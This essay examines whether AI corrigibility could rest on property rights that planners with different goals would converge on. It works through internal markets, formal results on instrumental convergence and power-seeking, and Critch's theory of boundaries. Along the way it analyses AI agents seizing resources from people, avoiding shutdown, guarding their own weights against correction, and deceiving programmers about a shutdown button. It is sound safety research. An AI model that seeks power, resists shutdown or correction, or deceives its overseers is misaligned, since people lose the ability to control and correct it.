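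An economy can have several equilibrium prices even when people care only about their own consumption. The thread's claim that there would be exactly one if people's demands did not depend on each other is therefore too strong as a general rule. When demands do depend on each other, an equilibrium often still exists, but the first welfare theorem no longer guarantees that it is efficient, because people affect each other in ways that no price covers.

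### Who starts with the robot-hours

The second welfare theorem covers every efficient allocation, including those in which one person has nearly everything. Prices can support any of these allocations, given a suitable starting distribution of wealth, so we cannot use prices to choose that distribution. This limitation matters more for the proposal than any of the corrections above.

The robot-hours example shows this in numbers. Suppose that A and B now belong to two people, Ana and Ben, who keep what their own projects yield and can pay each other for robot time. At a price of 3 they will use 7 and 5 hours, whoever owns the robots. But what each of them ends up with depends heavily on the owner:

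| Owner of the 12 hours at the start | Payment | Ana ends up with | Ben ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben pays 15 | 60.5 | 12.5 |
| Ben | Ana pays 21 | 24.5 | 48.5 |
| Each owns 6 | Ana pays 3 | 42.5 | 30.5 |

The total is 73 in every row. The robots do the same work at the same price, but 36 of the total belongs to a different person in the second row than in the first. In this example, how much robot time Ana and Ben want doesn't depend on how rich they are. It usually would, and then the starting distribution would also change the prices.

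A single planner doesn't have to settle who initially owns what, because payments between its projects are only numbers in a calculation. The weights in its goal determine how resources are divided, as initial ownership does between people. Doubling B's weight moved an hour from A to B without anyone arguing that B was entitled to it. The commenter who proposed the internal market said explicitly that it involves no concerns about redistribution. The internal market is therefore a good way to calculate an allocation, but it does little to show what belongs to whom.

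In reply to the original post, Harms asked, if the AI has money in its pocket, "do I get to spend that money?" He later replaced the money with matter and energy, and asked why such an AI would not learn to guard its resources against people. One answer in the thread was that people generally couldn't use these resources, since the AI would be using them for whatever they had asked it to do, but presumably they could turn down the AI's intensity. That answer assumes that someone is already entitled to turn it down, and no calculation of shadow prices would produce that entitlement. Choosing the initial owners is a separate problem, and economists since Ronald Coase have treated it as one.

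Paying the price of something is also different from respecting a right to it. If Ana owns the robots, she can refuse to sell them at 3 or any other price, whereas a project inside the planner has nobody in it who could refuse. An AI that needed Ana's workshop could calculate that it was worth 40 to her, pay her 40 and demolish it. The AI would have followed the rules of its internal market, but Ana would have lost her right to decide what happens to the workshop. A right to decide is more than a claim to compensation, so premise 2 has a problem if "paying the going price" is enough to count as respecting the division of control.

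The AI also could not be sure that 40 was the right figure. The planner knows the yields of A and B because both are parts of its own plan, but the AI would have to ask Ana and Ben about theirs. Suppose a third person owns the robots and Ben pretends that his project yields only 7*b* − *b*²/2. The price falls from 3 to 2.50, and Ben buys 4.5 hours instead of 5. After paying, he is left with about 14.6, compared with 12.5 if he had told the truth. The total yield falls from 73 to 72.75. The others lose more from Ben's lie than he gains, and the AI would need some way to detect it. The commenter was aware of this, and said that the internal market avoids such problems because it is "a calculation trick" in one head. An AI that deals with separate owners cannot avoid them in the same way.

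### Effects that are hard to price

The internal market also depends on finding externalities, meaning relevant effects that have no price yet. Its proposer was confident that a planner who understands everything would notice any such effect and promptly price it. For the proposer, corrigibility included taking part in this search.

The commenter who raised the problem of damage to a planner's reputation doubted this step. For some effects, finding the right price may take more computation than avoiding the effect altogether.

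Reputation is harder to price than heat because the expected loss from each action can depend on how many came before. Heat from A harms B by the same amount every hour, so a single price is enough. Suppose instead that an AI gains 1 from each trip its noisy robots make through a town. The residents will tolerate a certain number of trips and then close the road for good. If they close it, the AI loses 100. The AI knows only that the residents' limit is equally likely to be any whole number from 5 to 14. The first five trips are safe, but each further trip adds a 10% chance of losing 100, an expected loss of 10 for a gain of 1, so the AI should stop at five.

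No flat price per trip leads to this result. If the price is below 1, every trip looks worthwhile and the robots keep going until the road closes, and if it is above 1, the AI sends no robots. A limit of five trips achieves it. The AI can still consider exceptions, as that commenter suggested. For example, a sixth trip that would deliver urgent medicine worth 50 is worth the expected loss of 10. A planner could in theory write a price list that starts at 0 and jumps to 10 after the fifth trip, but that is effectively a limit. To write it, the planner also has to know how many trips the residents are likely to tolerate, which it may only learn by exceeding that number.

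The planner therefore still needs something like the original post's hard constraints, at least for effects that are harmless up to a point and then suddenly become very harmful. Such constraints may still be rare in practice, since most of what a planner uses is more like robot-hours than a town's patience.

Harms saw a different problem with a proposal that each instruction to an AI should come with a budget of approved influence over people. Someone who asks an AI to teach them philosophy, for example, accepts that the lessons will change how they think. Harms thought the idea was promising but imagined a propagandist who gives resources to any AI that brainwashes its principal into holding certain values. The AI could then use the influence approved for the philosophy lessons to instill those values instead, without exceeding the budget.

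The internal market's allowances are supposed to be interchangeable. This works for heat, because a unit of heat does the same damage whichever project emits it. Influence over a person's mind is different, because it matters what the person agreed to and whose purposes the influence serves. An AI could therefore buy every allowance it needed and still break the second of the 2015 requirements, that it does not manipulate the people in charge of it.

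## Whether different goals lead to the same division of control

A single planner can settle any question about its robots by asking how much each project contributes to its goal, but planners with different goals have no such common measure. The third premise is that this hardly matters, because most top-level goals would lead to much the same division of control. The formal work on instrumental convergence is the obvious place to look for support, but it bears on some meanings of "much the same division" far more than on others.

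### Four things that could converge

Imagine a valley with a river, a hill and a village. One planner wants as many paperclips as possible, another wants cathedrals, and each draws up a plan for the whole valley. The two plans could agree in four respects:

- **Which resources matter.** Both planners want the river, because it can drive machines.
- **Which constraints apply.** Both tell their projects not to silt up the river above the turbine, and to leave tools where others can find them.
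- **Where the lines between holdings run.** Both need to split the valley into parts that separate projects can manage. The cathedral planner might divide the hill by the quality of its stone. The paperclip planner wants the iron ore underneath and treats all the stone as rubble.
- **Who holds what.** The paperclip planner assigns the river to its wire mill, and the cathedral planner assigns it to its stone saws. Neither has any reason yet to assign it to the villagers.

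Property rights are convergent only if agents with different goals agree on who owns what. An AI could agree with the villagers about where the river's banks are, that the river is valuable and that nobody should fill it with silt, and still take it from them.

### Batteries, computers and robots

Harms predicted a universe of batteries, computers and robots. He thought an AI serving only widely shared subgoals would be fairly easy to build, but he could not see why it would respect agents with other terminal goals.

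The proposal relies on shared constraints to prevent this. There might still be a great deal of construction, but it would keep out of the way of other plans, and others could easily use the batteries and robots.

This leaves open whose subgoals count. If the paperclip planner clears the village to make room for batteries, it doesn't interfere with any of its own subgoals, because the villagers have no part in its plan, just like the taxi driver in another city.

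If the AI instead tried to keep the valley useful for a planner whose goal it does not know, Harms's prediction would apply again, because most possible goals have more use for a charged battery than for a village. The villagers' own goals would protect the village if the AI gave them enough weight, but that protection would come from the AI's concern for these particular people and would have little to do with convergence among goals in general.

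### When an agent leaves a region alone

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model a universe divided into separate regions. At each step an agent chooses an action in every region. Some actions need resources and some produce them. The agent scores each region by its final state and follows the plan with the highest total score. It is indifferent to a region if every state of that region gets the same score.

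An agent may extract resources from a region even if it is indifferent to what happens there. This depends on whether the region offers what the paper calls a *cheap lunch*, a course of action that returns all the resources it needs and yields some more. Solar panels are an example, since they eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. If a cheap lunch in the region is compatible with one of the agent's best plans, then at least one best plan extracts resources there. If those resources also allow the agent to do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every best plan extracts resources there.

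Another theorem covers an agent that cares somewhat about the region. Suppose that the best and worst states of the village differ by 30 in the agent's score, and that the agent can score 100 elsewhere without the village's resources. If a cheap lunch in the village would raise the score elsewhere to 140, every best plan takes resources from the village, because the gain of 40 is more than the 30 the agent could lose there. If the gain were only 20, the theorem would give no guarantee either way.

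Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an indifferent agent will spare Earth only if stripping it takes more resources than it yields, and every square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day. They therefore disagree with some writers who had argued that the much greater energy in space would be reason enough for a powerful AI to leave people alone.

They illustrate the model with a universe of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to get a unit of energy, which permanently turns the bit into an X, and it can spend a unit of energy to flip another bit. It wants as many 1s as possible, and some regions may count for more than others. Suppose people live in a region with four bits and want them to read 0110. If the agent gives this region no weight and there are at least four 0s elsewhere, it burns all four bits or all but one. If the agent values 1s in this region and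 has no other source of energy, it burns one of the 0s to flip the other and leaves, for example, X111. The people lose their pattern in both cases. Even the agent that values the region does not leave decisions about it to the people who live there.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the agent's designers choose the weights and could give the human region a large one, so that the agent would move resources into it from elsewhere. Thorstad also thinks the theorems about indifference add little, since everyone already knew that an AI with no concern for people would treat them badly. These are reasonable objections to a general forecast of catastrophe, but they do not support the third premise. If a region is safe because designers gave it a large weight, its safety depends on the AI's top-level goal, whereas convergent property rights were supposed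 to hold for almost any such goal.

### Keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use a model without regions. An agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. The power of a state *s* is a measure of how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

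V\* is the highest total reward available from *s*, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose that rewards are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state, the state's power is 2/3, because the larger of two such rewards averages 2/3.

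The main theorems concern what is best for "most" reward functions, where "most" is defined by counting the ways to assign the same rewards to different states. Suppose an agent at a fork can go left and settle in A, or go right and settle in either B or C. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these places. In four of them the 3 is on the right, so an agent that cares about the long run should go right. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one branch contains a copy of everything the other offers, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one. Models often represent shutdown as a single state with no way out, and for most shuffles, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward does best to avoid it.

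The same mathematics gives some support to shared constraints. In one example, a robot crosses a room with a vase in it. Breaking the vase would leave the robot with fewer options, so for most reward functions it is better not to break it straight away. The robot would look considerate, like the baker who takes care of the oven. But it is preserving its own options. If it locked a gate that the whole village uses and kept the key, it would have as many options as before and everyone else would have fewer.

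Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents who care enough about the future tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They do not prove this, and they write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power in their sense takes power from others.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that people often conflate: that certain things would help agents with many different goals, that many agents would pursue those things, and that many agents would pursue them so far that humanity permanently lost control. Thorstad could use more money, for example, but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

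Thorstad then questions what one can learn from counting shuffles. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does only harmless things, such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that going there is at least as good as the alternatives for most reward functions. If agents really would go, designers have an easy way to retire them. If agents would not go because the states in Dreamland are all much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and the argument that they will avoid shutdown is weaker as well.

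Thorstad adds that agents act on the values they have, not shuffled versions of them. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have valued them the other way round. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they think it may be hard to find one that does not reward harmful power-seeking.

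The property-rights proposal faces the same difficulty with the word "most". The villagers need the goals of the AIs around them to lead to a division of control they can accept. Even with a proof about most shuffles of a reward function, they would know little about whether those goals do.

### How far agreement on resources goes

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) makes fewer assumptions about the environment. An agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. Its power is the range of probabilities it can give to these outcomes. Tarsney considers an agent whose goal is generated at random. The process favours no outcome in advance and rules out no goal, except that the agent will almost certainly prefer some outcomes to others.

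If one option allows everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it than the other. If the option expands the agent's control in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent chooses it with probability 1. This is good evidence for agreement on general-purpose resources. But most real choices involve giving up one kind of control to get another, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with random goals will tend to choose.

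The proof compares two kinds of control. With four possible outcomes, the first option lets the agent rule out one outcome and gives the other three equal chances. The second lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. Which is better depends on how easily the agent is pleased:

| Agent | Chance of a good outcome if it rules one out | Chance of a good outcome if it raises one |
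|---|---|---|
| Content with any of three outcomes | 1 | 5/6 |
| Content with only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

In the valley, a planner whose goals are easily satisfied might work on flood defences, while one with demanding goals would want whatever its one large project needs.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, is more sceptical. A billion dollars would help Gallow reach many ends, but he does not try to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and might well fail. An AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible likewise should not stop to gather resources on the way. Gallow studies an agent with randomly sampled desires and finds that it tends to leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and favour choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general tendency to acquire resources or to survive. In a one-off choice between two acts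 with different expected consequences, random desires are equally likely to favour either act.

That last result depends heavily on what "random" means. Gallow assumes that how much an agent likes one possible world is independent of how much it likes any other. But a planner who likes a world with a million paperclips will presumably like it just as much if a pebble on Mars is in a different place. Ordinary goals have patterns of this kind. When the pattern is "the more, the better", energy and machines usually help. The claim that different goals agree on the usefulness of resources therefore seems fairly well supported for open-ended goals, but much less so for errands such as fetching milk.

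If Gallow is right that the agreement is weaker than people thought, there is less reason to fear a scramble for resources. But the third premise requires a lot of agreement between planners, so it is also less likely to hold.

### Competition for the same things

These results all concern what is useful to the agent itself, and none of them gives the agent a reason to leave something useful under someone else's control. If that thing is scarce, agents with different goals have a reason to compete for it because they all value it.

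Suppose that the paperclip planner holds the river and the cathedral planner holds the hill. In one version of the story they need different things, and in the other they need the same things:

| | Value of river and hill to the paperclip planner | Value of river and hill to the cathedral planner | Gain from taking the other's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different needs | 10 and 1 | 1 and 10 | 1 |
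| Same needs | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 | 10 |

If a planner can be sure of seizing the other's part but would lose 4 by doing so, it should attack when their needs are the same and leave the other alone when their needs differ. Instrumental convergence makes it more likely that their needs are the same, which makes it harder for the planners to respect each other's property.

The problem is worst for very powerful agents. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most useful for prediction when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning that it could bring about almost any outcome it liked. Nearly every goal makes such power attractive, so almost every planner, including both planners in the valley example, would rank highest the division in which it controls everything itself.

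One person's power does not always reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are so meek that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has complete power over the order without taking any from the others. But if they want different toppings and refuse to give way, one of them can decide only if the others cannot prevent it. The friends avoid this conflict because they defer to each other, and the property-rights proposal was supposed to explain why an AI would defer.

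Gallow also sees no reason to assume that power is zero-sum between an AI and humanity, if power means the ability to pursue one's own ends. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering people might even leave an AI with fewer options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with. That might give an AI a reason to keep people around, but it is a weak reason to let them keep the river.

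The agent that Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe will trade with others only as long as trade brings in more than force. Agents may also settle on conventions that limit their competition. In both cases, agents respect a holding because of how they deal with each other, including how strong each of them is, not because each has separately worked out that the other should have it. The formal work therefore gives the third premise no support on the question of who holds what.

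### Shared constraints and dividing lines

The case for shared constraints is stronger, within limits. Planners with many different goals have reason to avoid breaking things they may need later, but this doesn't extend to things they have no use for. If the paperclip planner ran all its machines on coal, it would have no reason to keep its projects from silting up the river. We can expect planners to share constraints roughly to the extent that they use the same resources, and each will apply those constraints for the benefit of its own plan.

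The formal models build in the boundaries between holdings, so they do not test whether planners would draw the same ones. Benson-Tilsen and Soares start with a list of regions and acknowledge that real physics has no built-in boundaries between them. Turner and colleagues start with a list of states, and Tarsney with a list of outcomes. The choice of list can change the result, as in Dreamland, where dividing one state into many reversed the prediction.

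Money may make agreement on the lines look easier than it is. One commenter in the forum discussion considered the pursuit of money a very special instrumental goal and warned against generalising from it. People have already agreed on money's units, and it can change hands without damage. The hill has no such units, and the two planners would divide it differently because one wants the stone and the other wants what lies beneath it. They have more reason to agree about the turbine, since half a turbine is no use to either of them.

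## Boundaries as a division that does not depend on goals

The two planners would divide the hill differently, but they would probably agree on where a villager's body ends. Skin separates what happens inside the villager from what happens outside, whatever an onlooker wants. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, has developed a theory of such edges, which he calls *boundaries*. If the world already contains boundaries, planners with different goals could find the same ones, and an AI could respect them without knowing anyone's goals.

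### From cell membranes to firewalls

Critch introduced the idea in a July 2022 essay. The essay's summary, reproduced by the LessWrong Curated Podcast (2022), describes boundaries as a concept missing from the axioms of game theory and bargaining theory. A boundary separates the inside of a living system from the outside and limits what crosses between them. Living systems here include much more than organisms. Critch's examples of boundaries in *Acausal normalcy* (2023) are a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, the firewall around a computer network, a lasting separation between social groups, and a national border.

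Critch defines respecting a boundary as approaching it only in ways that depend on the consent of whoever is on the other side. He compares the norm of getting people's consent before entering their homes with the norm of finding out each season's fashions and copying them. Many people feel that the fashion norm is shallower, and Critch thinks this is because the norm about homes concerns a boundary.

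He gives boundaries priority over preferences because boundaries are easier to verify. We usually have to infer people's preferences from their behavior, but anyone with good enough instruments could in principle find a boundary by measuring what influences what.

### What each side gets if bargaining fails

In bargaining theory, the *disagreement point* is what each party gets if they fail to agree. John Nash's standard solution picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over this point. If they can divide a total freely, this solution splits the gain from agreeing equally between them.

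Suppose that the paperclip planner and the villagers can produce 100 together. The result depends heavily on what happens if the talks fail:

| If the talks fail | Planner gets | Villagers get | Gain from agreeing | Agreed division (planner, villagers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side stays out of the other's boundary | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50, 50 |
| The planner seizes the village | 70 | 0 | 30 | 85, 15 |

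The parties want the same things in both rows, so their preferences alone cannot determine which disagreement point to use. Critch proposes using boundaries to choose it, because both sides can identify the outcome in which each leaves the other's boundary alone. The villagers would then bargain from a protected position.

But a planner strong enough to seize the village has no reason to accept this starting point just because the planner can identify it. The proposal also assumes that staying out of each other's boundaries determines what each side gets. If both want the river and it lies inside nobody's boundary, they still have to settle who uses it if the talks fail.

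### How to measure a boundary

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), Critch tries to define boundaries without referring to goals. He treats the world as a sequence of complete states, each of which depends only on the one before, and divides every state into four parts. The *viscera* V are the inside of the system, such as a person's brain and organs. The *active boundary* A consists of features that the inside mostly controls, such as speech and hand movements. The *passive boundary* P consists of features that the outside mostly controls, such as light reaching the eyes. The *environment* E is everything else.

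If the boundary is perfect, the environment affects the inside only through P, and the inside affects the environment only through A. Critch measures departures from this with *conditional mutual information*. I(X ; Y | Z) is the number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z. With a prime for the state one step later, the two kinds of leakage are

infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

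exfiltration = I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E),

which Critch combines over time, for instance by taking the average or the maximum. Real boundaries always leak a little, so he calls them approximate directed Markov blankets. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that screens off the rest. Once someone knows the blanket, the outside gives no further information about the inside.

Suppose a villager sees rain and picks up an umbrella. The rain influences her only through her senses. Someone who knew the state of her brain and senses could predict her action equally well without looking at the sky, so infiltration is zero. Now suppose a neighbour attaches a device to a nerve in her arm. Every minute, the device tosses a fair coin and jerks the arm upwards if it lands heads. Someone who knew everything about her brain and senses could no longer predict the arm's next movement without seeing the coin,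 so infiltration is 1 bit per minute. If a loose wire makes the device fail on half of the heads, infiltration falls to about 0.31 bits per minute.

Exfiltration is information flowing out across the boundary. If the villager sits still and says nothing while a scanner reads from her brain which of two equally likely candidates she will vote for, 1 bit has leaked out. The measure therefore covers privacy as well as physical interference.

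The definition also requires that the system make decisions that keep it going. Critch looks for a *decision rule* that predicts the next V and A from the current V, A and P. If one rule fits well for a long time, little can have leaked in, and the system's own choices cannot have destroyed its boundary.

### Boundaries that the formula misjudges

Critch leaves the choice of decision rules open, which lets in some spurious boundaries. A sealed jar, for example, keeps out the world better than a person does, and the rule "stay as you are" predicts it very well. The definition can also fit nested systems, such as a cell, an organ, a person, a household and a country, and it may fit a tumour. The formula doesn't refer to anyone's goals, but someone still has to decide which of these systems to protect and how much leakage to allow.

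Infiltration also understates interference that is very regular. If the coin in the neighbour's device lands heads 99% of the time, infiltration drops from 1 bit to about 0.08, and if it always lands heads, infiltration is zero. The villager has less control over her arm than before, but the coin's outcome no longer carries any information. A decision rule under which her arm goes up every minute would fit perfectly, so the device's work would count as her own choice. Fixing this would require asking what would happen if somebody switched the device off. Critch's leakage formulas don't address that question because they measure only information, although his diagrams do describe causes.

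Scott Garrabrant, whose own theory of agents resembles Critch's, praised the attention to the direction of influence but doubted that a boundary divides neatly into active and passive parts, because some features might be controlled by both sides or by neither. Critch replied that one could measure how much each side controls each feature and assign the feature accordingly. Garrabrant also objected to describing a system as something that persists along a single timeline.

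*Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022) argues that organisms continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries, so stable Markov blankets do not describe them. Critch's four parts need not be fixed regions of space, so a boundary could in principle survive the replacement of its material, as skin does. But this reply is harder to defend for a baby, which begins inside another person and acquires a boundary over years.

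According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about whether boundaries reflect the structure of the world or only the way our minds organise it. The third premise could be true in either case, as long as very different minds organise the world in the same way. This seems likely for human bodies, because a planner trying to predict what villagers do would find it much easier to model each villager separately.

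### An AI with a boundary of its own

Critch listed corrigibility and limits on impact among eight AI alignment problems that a better theory of boundaries should help with, and discussed them in December 2022. He describes an AI that resists correction as one that protects its own processing too well for people to access and change it. A corrigible AI opens the boundary around its processing, and a solution to the corrigibility problem would specify when and how.

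In the forum discussion, an AI was corrigible because it stayed out of what belonged to others, whereas Critch considers an AI corrigible because it lets others cross its own boundary. The two ideas can conflict, because a capable AI that keeps itself running could satisfy Critch's definition of a living system. A general norm of respecting boundaries would then protect its weights as it protects a villager's skull, and programmers who changed the AI without its consent would break the norm. Critch's definition has no exception for AIs, so anyone who wants both respect for boundaries and corrigibility has to add one.

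Boundaries are more directly useful for limiting an AI's impact. An AI should do enough, which usually means keeping some living system working, without doing too much, which often means violating another system's boundary. This standard is a better guide than the amount of change an AI causes. An AI that builds a bridge at the villagers' request changes the valley a good deal without violating anyone's boundary, but it would violate the villagers' boundaries if it secretly read their diaries, even though that changes almost nothing.

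Critch adds that many jobs come with a goal and a *scope*, which limits how someone may pursue the goal and sometimes even what they should think about. An electrician repairing a thermostat should not sneak into the living room to unplug a heater, even to prevent electrical faults, or make the thermostat send emails from the customer's account. Critch thinks it is a mistake to combine the goal and the scope into a single objective, though he finds Lagrangian duality a tempting way to do it. He would therefore reject the internal market as an account of these limits, since a market would allow the electrician to send the emails if the benefit exceeded the price.

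### Would very different minds respect boundaries?

Even if everyone can find the same boundaries, they need a reason to respect them. In *Part 3a*, Critch speculated that colonies of living systems tend to develop standard ways of respecting boundaries, and suspected there was a theorem behind this. In *Acausal normalcy*, he considered civilisations that have no contact with each other but can reason about which norms they would all support. He thought respect for boundaries was probably one of these norms, because boundaries are basic to the existence of the beings doing the reasoning, but he put off arguing for this in detail.

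*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026) gives the fuller argument. It uses the idea of a *Schelling point*, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. For example, if two people have agreed to meet in Paris during the day and every phone network fails, Critch expects them both to go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. He then applies this idea to moral questions. Suppose the members of a population have to call something good or bad without conferring, and they all know that everyone is trying to give the most common answer. Critch calls the answer they would most often give the Schelling answer for that population, and he takes the population to include every kind of successful civilisation.

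His main example is stealing. He explained in the comments that he had looked for an ordinary word for taking things out of someone else's boundary, and this was the closest. In his definition, stealing violates the resource boundaries of an agent that is capable of coordinating with others. The thief acts without permission and in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. The argument has five steps:

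1. It is easy to imagine a civilisation that condemns stealing. Anything that makes plans needs some of its resources to stay where it left them.
2. It is hard to imagine one that openly approves of stealing, since all its parts would have to spend heavily on guarding themselves against each other.
3. Intelligent beings would easily notice this difference.
4. Beings who are trying to match each other's answers would expect the rest to notice it too, and would settle on the answer with the simple argument behind it.
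5. The most common answer would therefore be that stealing is bad.

"Bad" here means only that stealing counts against an action, so other considerations may outweigh it. Critch distinguishes between recognising a norm and following it. He has known communities where most members were having premarital sex, although everyone would have named "premarital sex is bad" as the expected answer. In *Acausal normalcy* he strongly suspected that AIs would not automatically discover and obey such norms, and the later essay repeats that AIs, like people, can recognise a norm and break it.

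The argument is persuasive for civilisations with many interdependent parts. But Critch states that it presupposes no particular property regime, because even a society that shares everything needs stable expectations about access. It therefore supports a shared rule against upsetting the existing division, whatever that is. The rule protects the villagers if they have always controlled the river, but it protects the paperclip planner if the planner took the river a century ago and everyone has adjusted.

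Critch also does not count stable predation and parasitism as stealing, since everyone expects them. For the same reason, a planner that took a tenth of the harvest every autumn might not be stealing under this definition.

### Doubts about the agreement

Wei Dai, a commenter on the essay, thought that stealing might be an important idea only for beings like us. He regularly shuts down AI coding agents that have gone wrong and reclaims their resources. A civilisation of countless agents that all served one central superintelligence might work the same way. It might approve of taking things without asking, because asking wastes time, or it might never think about it.

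Critch replied that if someone constantly redirects what an agent produces, it makes more sense to draw the boundary around the larger system containing both. That is a reasonable way to describe software but an uncomfortable way to protect people, because the more thoroughly someone is controlled, the less of a boundary there is to violate. The neighbour's device had the same effect on the infiltration formula.

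Another commenter said that a civilisation which robs outsiders would consider the question badly posed. It would split the question in two and expect others to agree that stealing from one's own group is bad and stealing from outsiders is good. Critch answered that groups belong to something larger, which benefits from trade and suffers from theft as a single group does. This reply works as long as the groups need each other, but a planner that already controls the valley and needs nothing from the villagers belongs to no larger system that would suffer from its theft.

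A reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* argued that people usually have reason to be considerate so that others will be considerate in return, but that this reason is weaker for an agent that others can hardly threaten. Such an agent might also think that humans are not advanced enough to count. The reviewer found it plausible that boundaries matter for norms of consideration, but thought that Critch had produced few compelling mathematical models to support the idea. In answer to a similar worry, Critch speculated that most beings would support a norm of mercy as insurance against becoming powerless one day. This would not persuade an agent that was confident of keeping its power.

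Schelling points also depend on what people know about each other. One commenter, who had lived in Paris for most of his life, thought of the square in front of Notre-Dame before he thought of the Eiffel Tower. People may still agree on very simple rules despite such differences, but probably not on complicated ones. In *Constructing and coordinating around complex boundaries*, Benson-Tilsen (2025) argues that even a slightly more complex rule is much harder to coordinate on, because people have to know how others will apply it and what others expect of them. "Boundary" in this essay means a shared criterion, such as the point at which an embryo counts as a person, rather than a membrane. Benson-Tilsen adds that exceptions encourage people to lobby for exceptions of their own.

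A rule against cutting into people's bodies is simple enough to coordinate on, but it needs exceptions for surgery and emergencies, and land law needs far more. Benson-Tilsen thinks people can make a complex rule easier to use by spreading the knowledge it relies on, until everyone knows that everyone else understands it. AIs might easily do this among themselves, but villagers would also need to understand the rule well enough to notice when an AI was breaking it.

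### Boundaries as something to build in

An AI designer can use boundaries without assuming that AIs will come to respect them on their own. David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, takes this approach in the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024). He agrees that locating and protecting the important boundaries, mainly those around people, would achieve much of what "safety" means. He ultimately wants to state formal prohibitions on doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding humans from cooperation. He accepts that designers would have to specify some other things separately, such as clean air and clean water.

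For the last of these aims, davidad suggested using boundaries to identify the humans in the world, though he had not thought about this much. The AI would then treat them as players in a cooperative game, even if it could predict them well enough to treat them as part of the environment. His interviewer replied that if someone had a detailed scan of your brain and could simulate you, you would no longer look like an independent agent to them, and the idea of a boundary would no longer apply. Davidad's suggestion would therefore require a rule that the AI follows regardless of how well it understands people.

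Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, uses boundaries to separate two fears about AI. One is that AIs will kill people, steal from them and overthrow their governments. The other is that AIs with different values will peacefully gain influence over the future. Carlsmith imagines a group of people who like paperclips and fill their own garages with boxes of them, but who obey the law and treat others kindly. Most liberals would leave them alone, as they would stamp collectors. Carlsmith would call a wish to stop them a *meddling preference*, which is a preference about what other people do within a space that is properly theirs.

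The paperclip planner values much the same thing as these people, but it doesn't recognise any space as properly belonging to someone else. Many ways of valuing outcomes share this feature, because they rank states of the whole world, including other people's backyards. Carlsmith therefore thinks that respect for boundaries has to come from an additional part of an agent's ethics, unless others have the power to enforce it. He explicitly does not claim that many kinds of agent would converge on this ethic. He also leaves open when something comes to belong to someone, whether wild animals have a right to their territory, and whether one may tax rich paperclip lovers to help the poor.

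### Surgery, smoke, persuasion and a surrounded house

Surgery is davidad's example of a boundary crossing that people want. A patient may agree to let a surgeon cut out a tumour, but an AI that prevented every cut to the skin would stop the operation. Critch's theory can explain why the AI should allow it. He describes two single-celled organisms that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Neither violates the other's boundary, because each opens its membrane in accordance with its own decision rule. Similarly, the surgeon doesn't violate the patient's boundary, because the patient decided to allow the operation.

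But the patient is unconscious and agreed to only one procedure. If the surgeon also removes a healthy kidney through the same cut, the theory needs a record of what the patient agreed to, so that it can count the removal as a violation. Davidad hoped that Critch's idea of "boundary protocols" would cover consent, but did not see how to work out the mathematics.

Pollution raises a problem of quantity. Smoke from the planner's furnace is easy to describe as a violation because it crosses the villagers' fences and enters their lungs, but the carbon dioxide in a neighbour's breath does the same. One commenter on the dialogue doubted that there is a single convincing rule for how much of a toxin one person may feed another. If the planner poisons the river instead, nothing enters anyone's body until somebody drinks, but the villagers have to choose between poisoned water and none. This is presumably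 why davidad's specification needed a separate entry for clean water.

The formula does not measure the harm done by persuasion. Suppose an AI tells a villager that a rotten bridge is safe. The lie reaches her through her ears, which belong to the passive boundary, where outside influence is supposed to enter. Once we know what she heard, the AI's intentions do not help us predict what she will do, so infiltration is zero, as it would be for an honest warning. Critch suggests a further norm for such cases, that if people open their minds to you, you should give them beliefs that are true and helpful. That seems right, but the norm concerns the content of what crosses the boundary, so measuring infiltration cannot replace it. An AI that only kept infiltration low could still deceive its programmers about a shutdown button.

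Finally, suppose the planner buys all the land around a villager's house from willing sellers, then refuses to let anyone cross it. The planner has violated neither the villager's boundary nor the sellers' rights, but the villager can no longer leave to buy food. Many legal systems deal with this by giving the owner of an enclosed plot a right of way over a neighbour's land, which is a new property right that does not correspond to any membrane.

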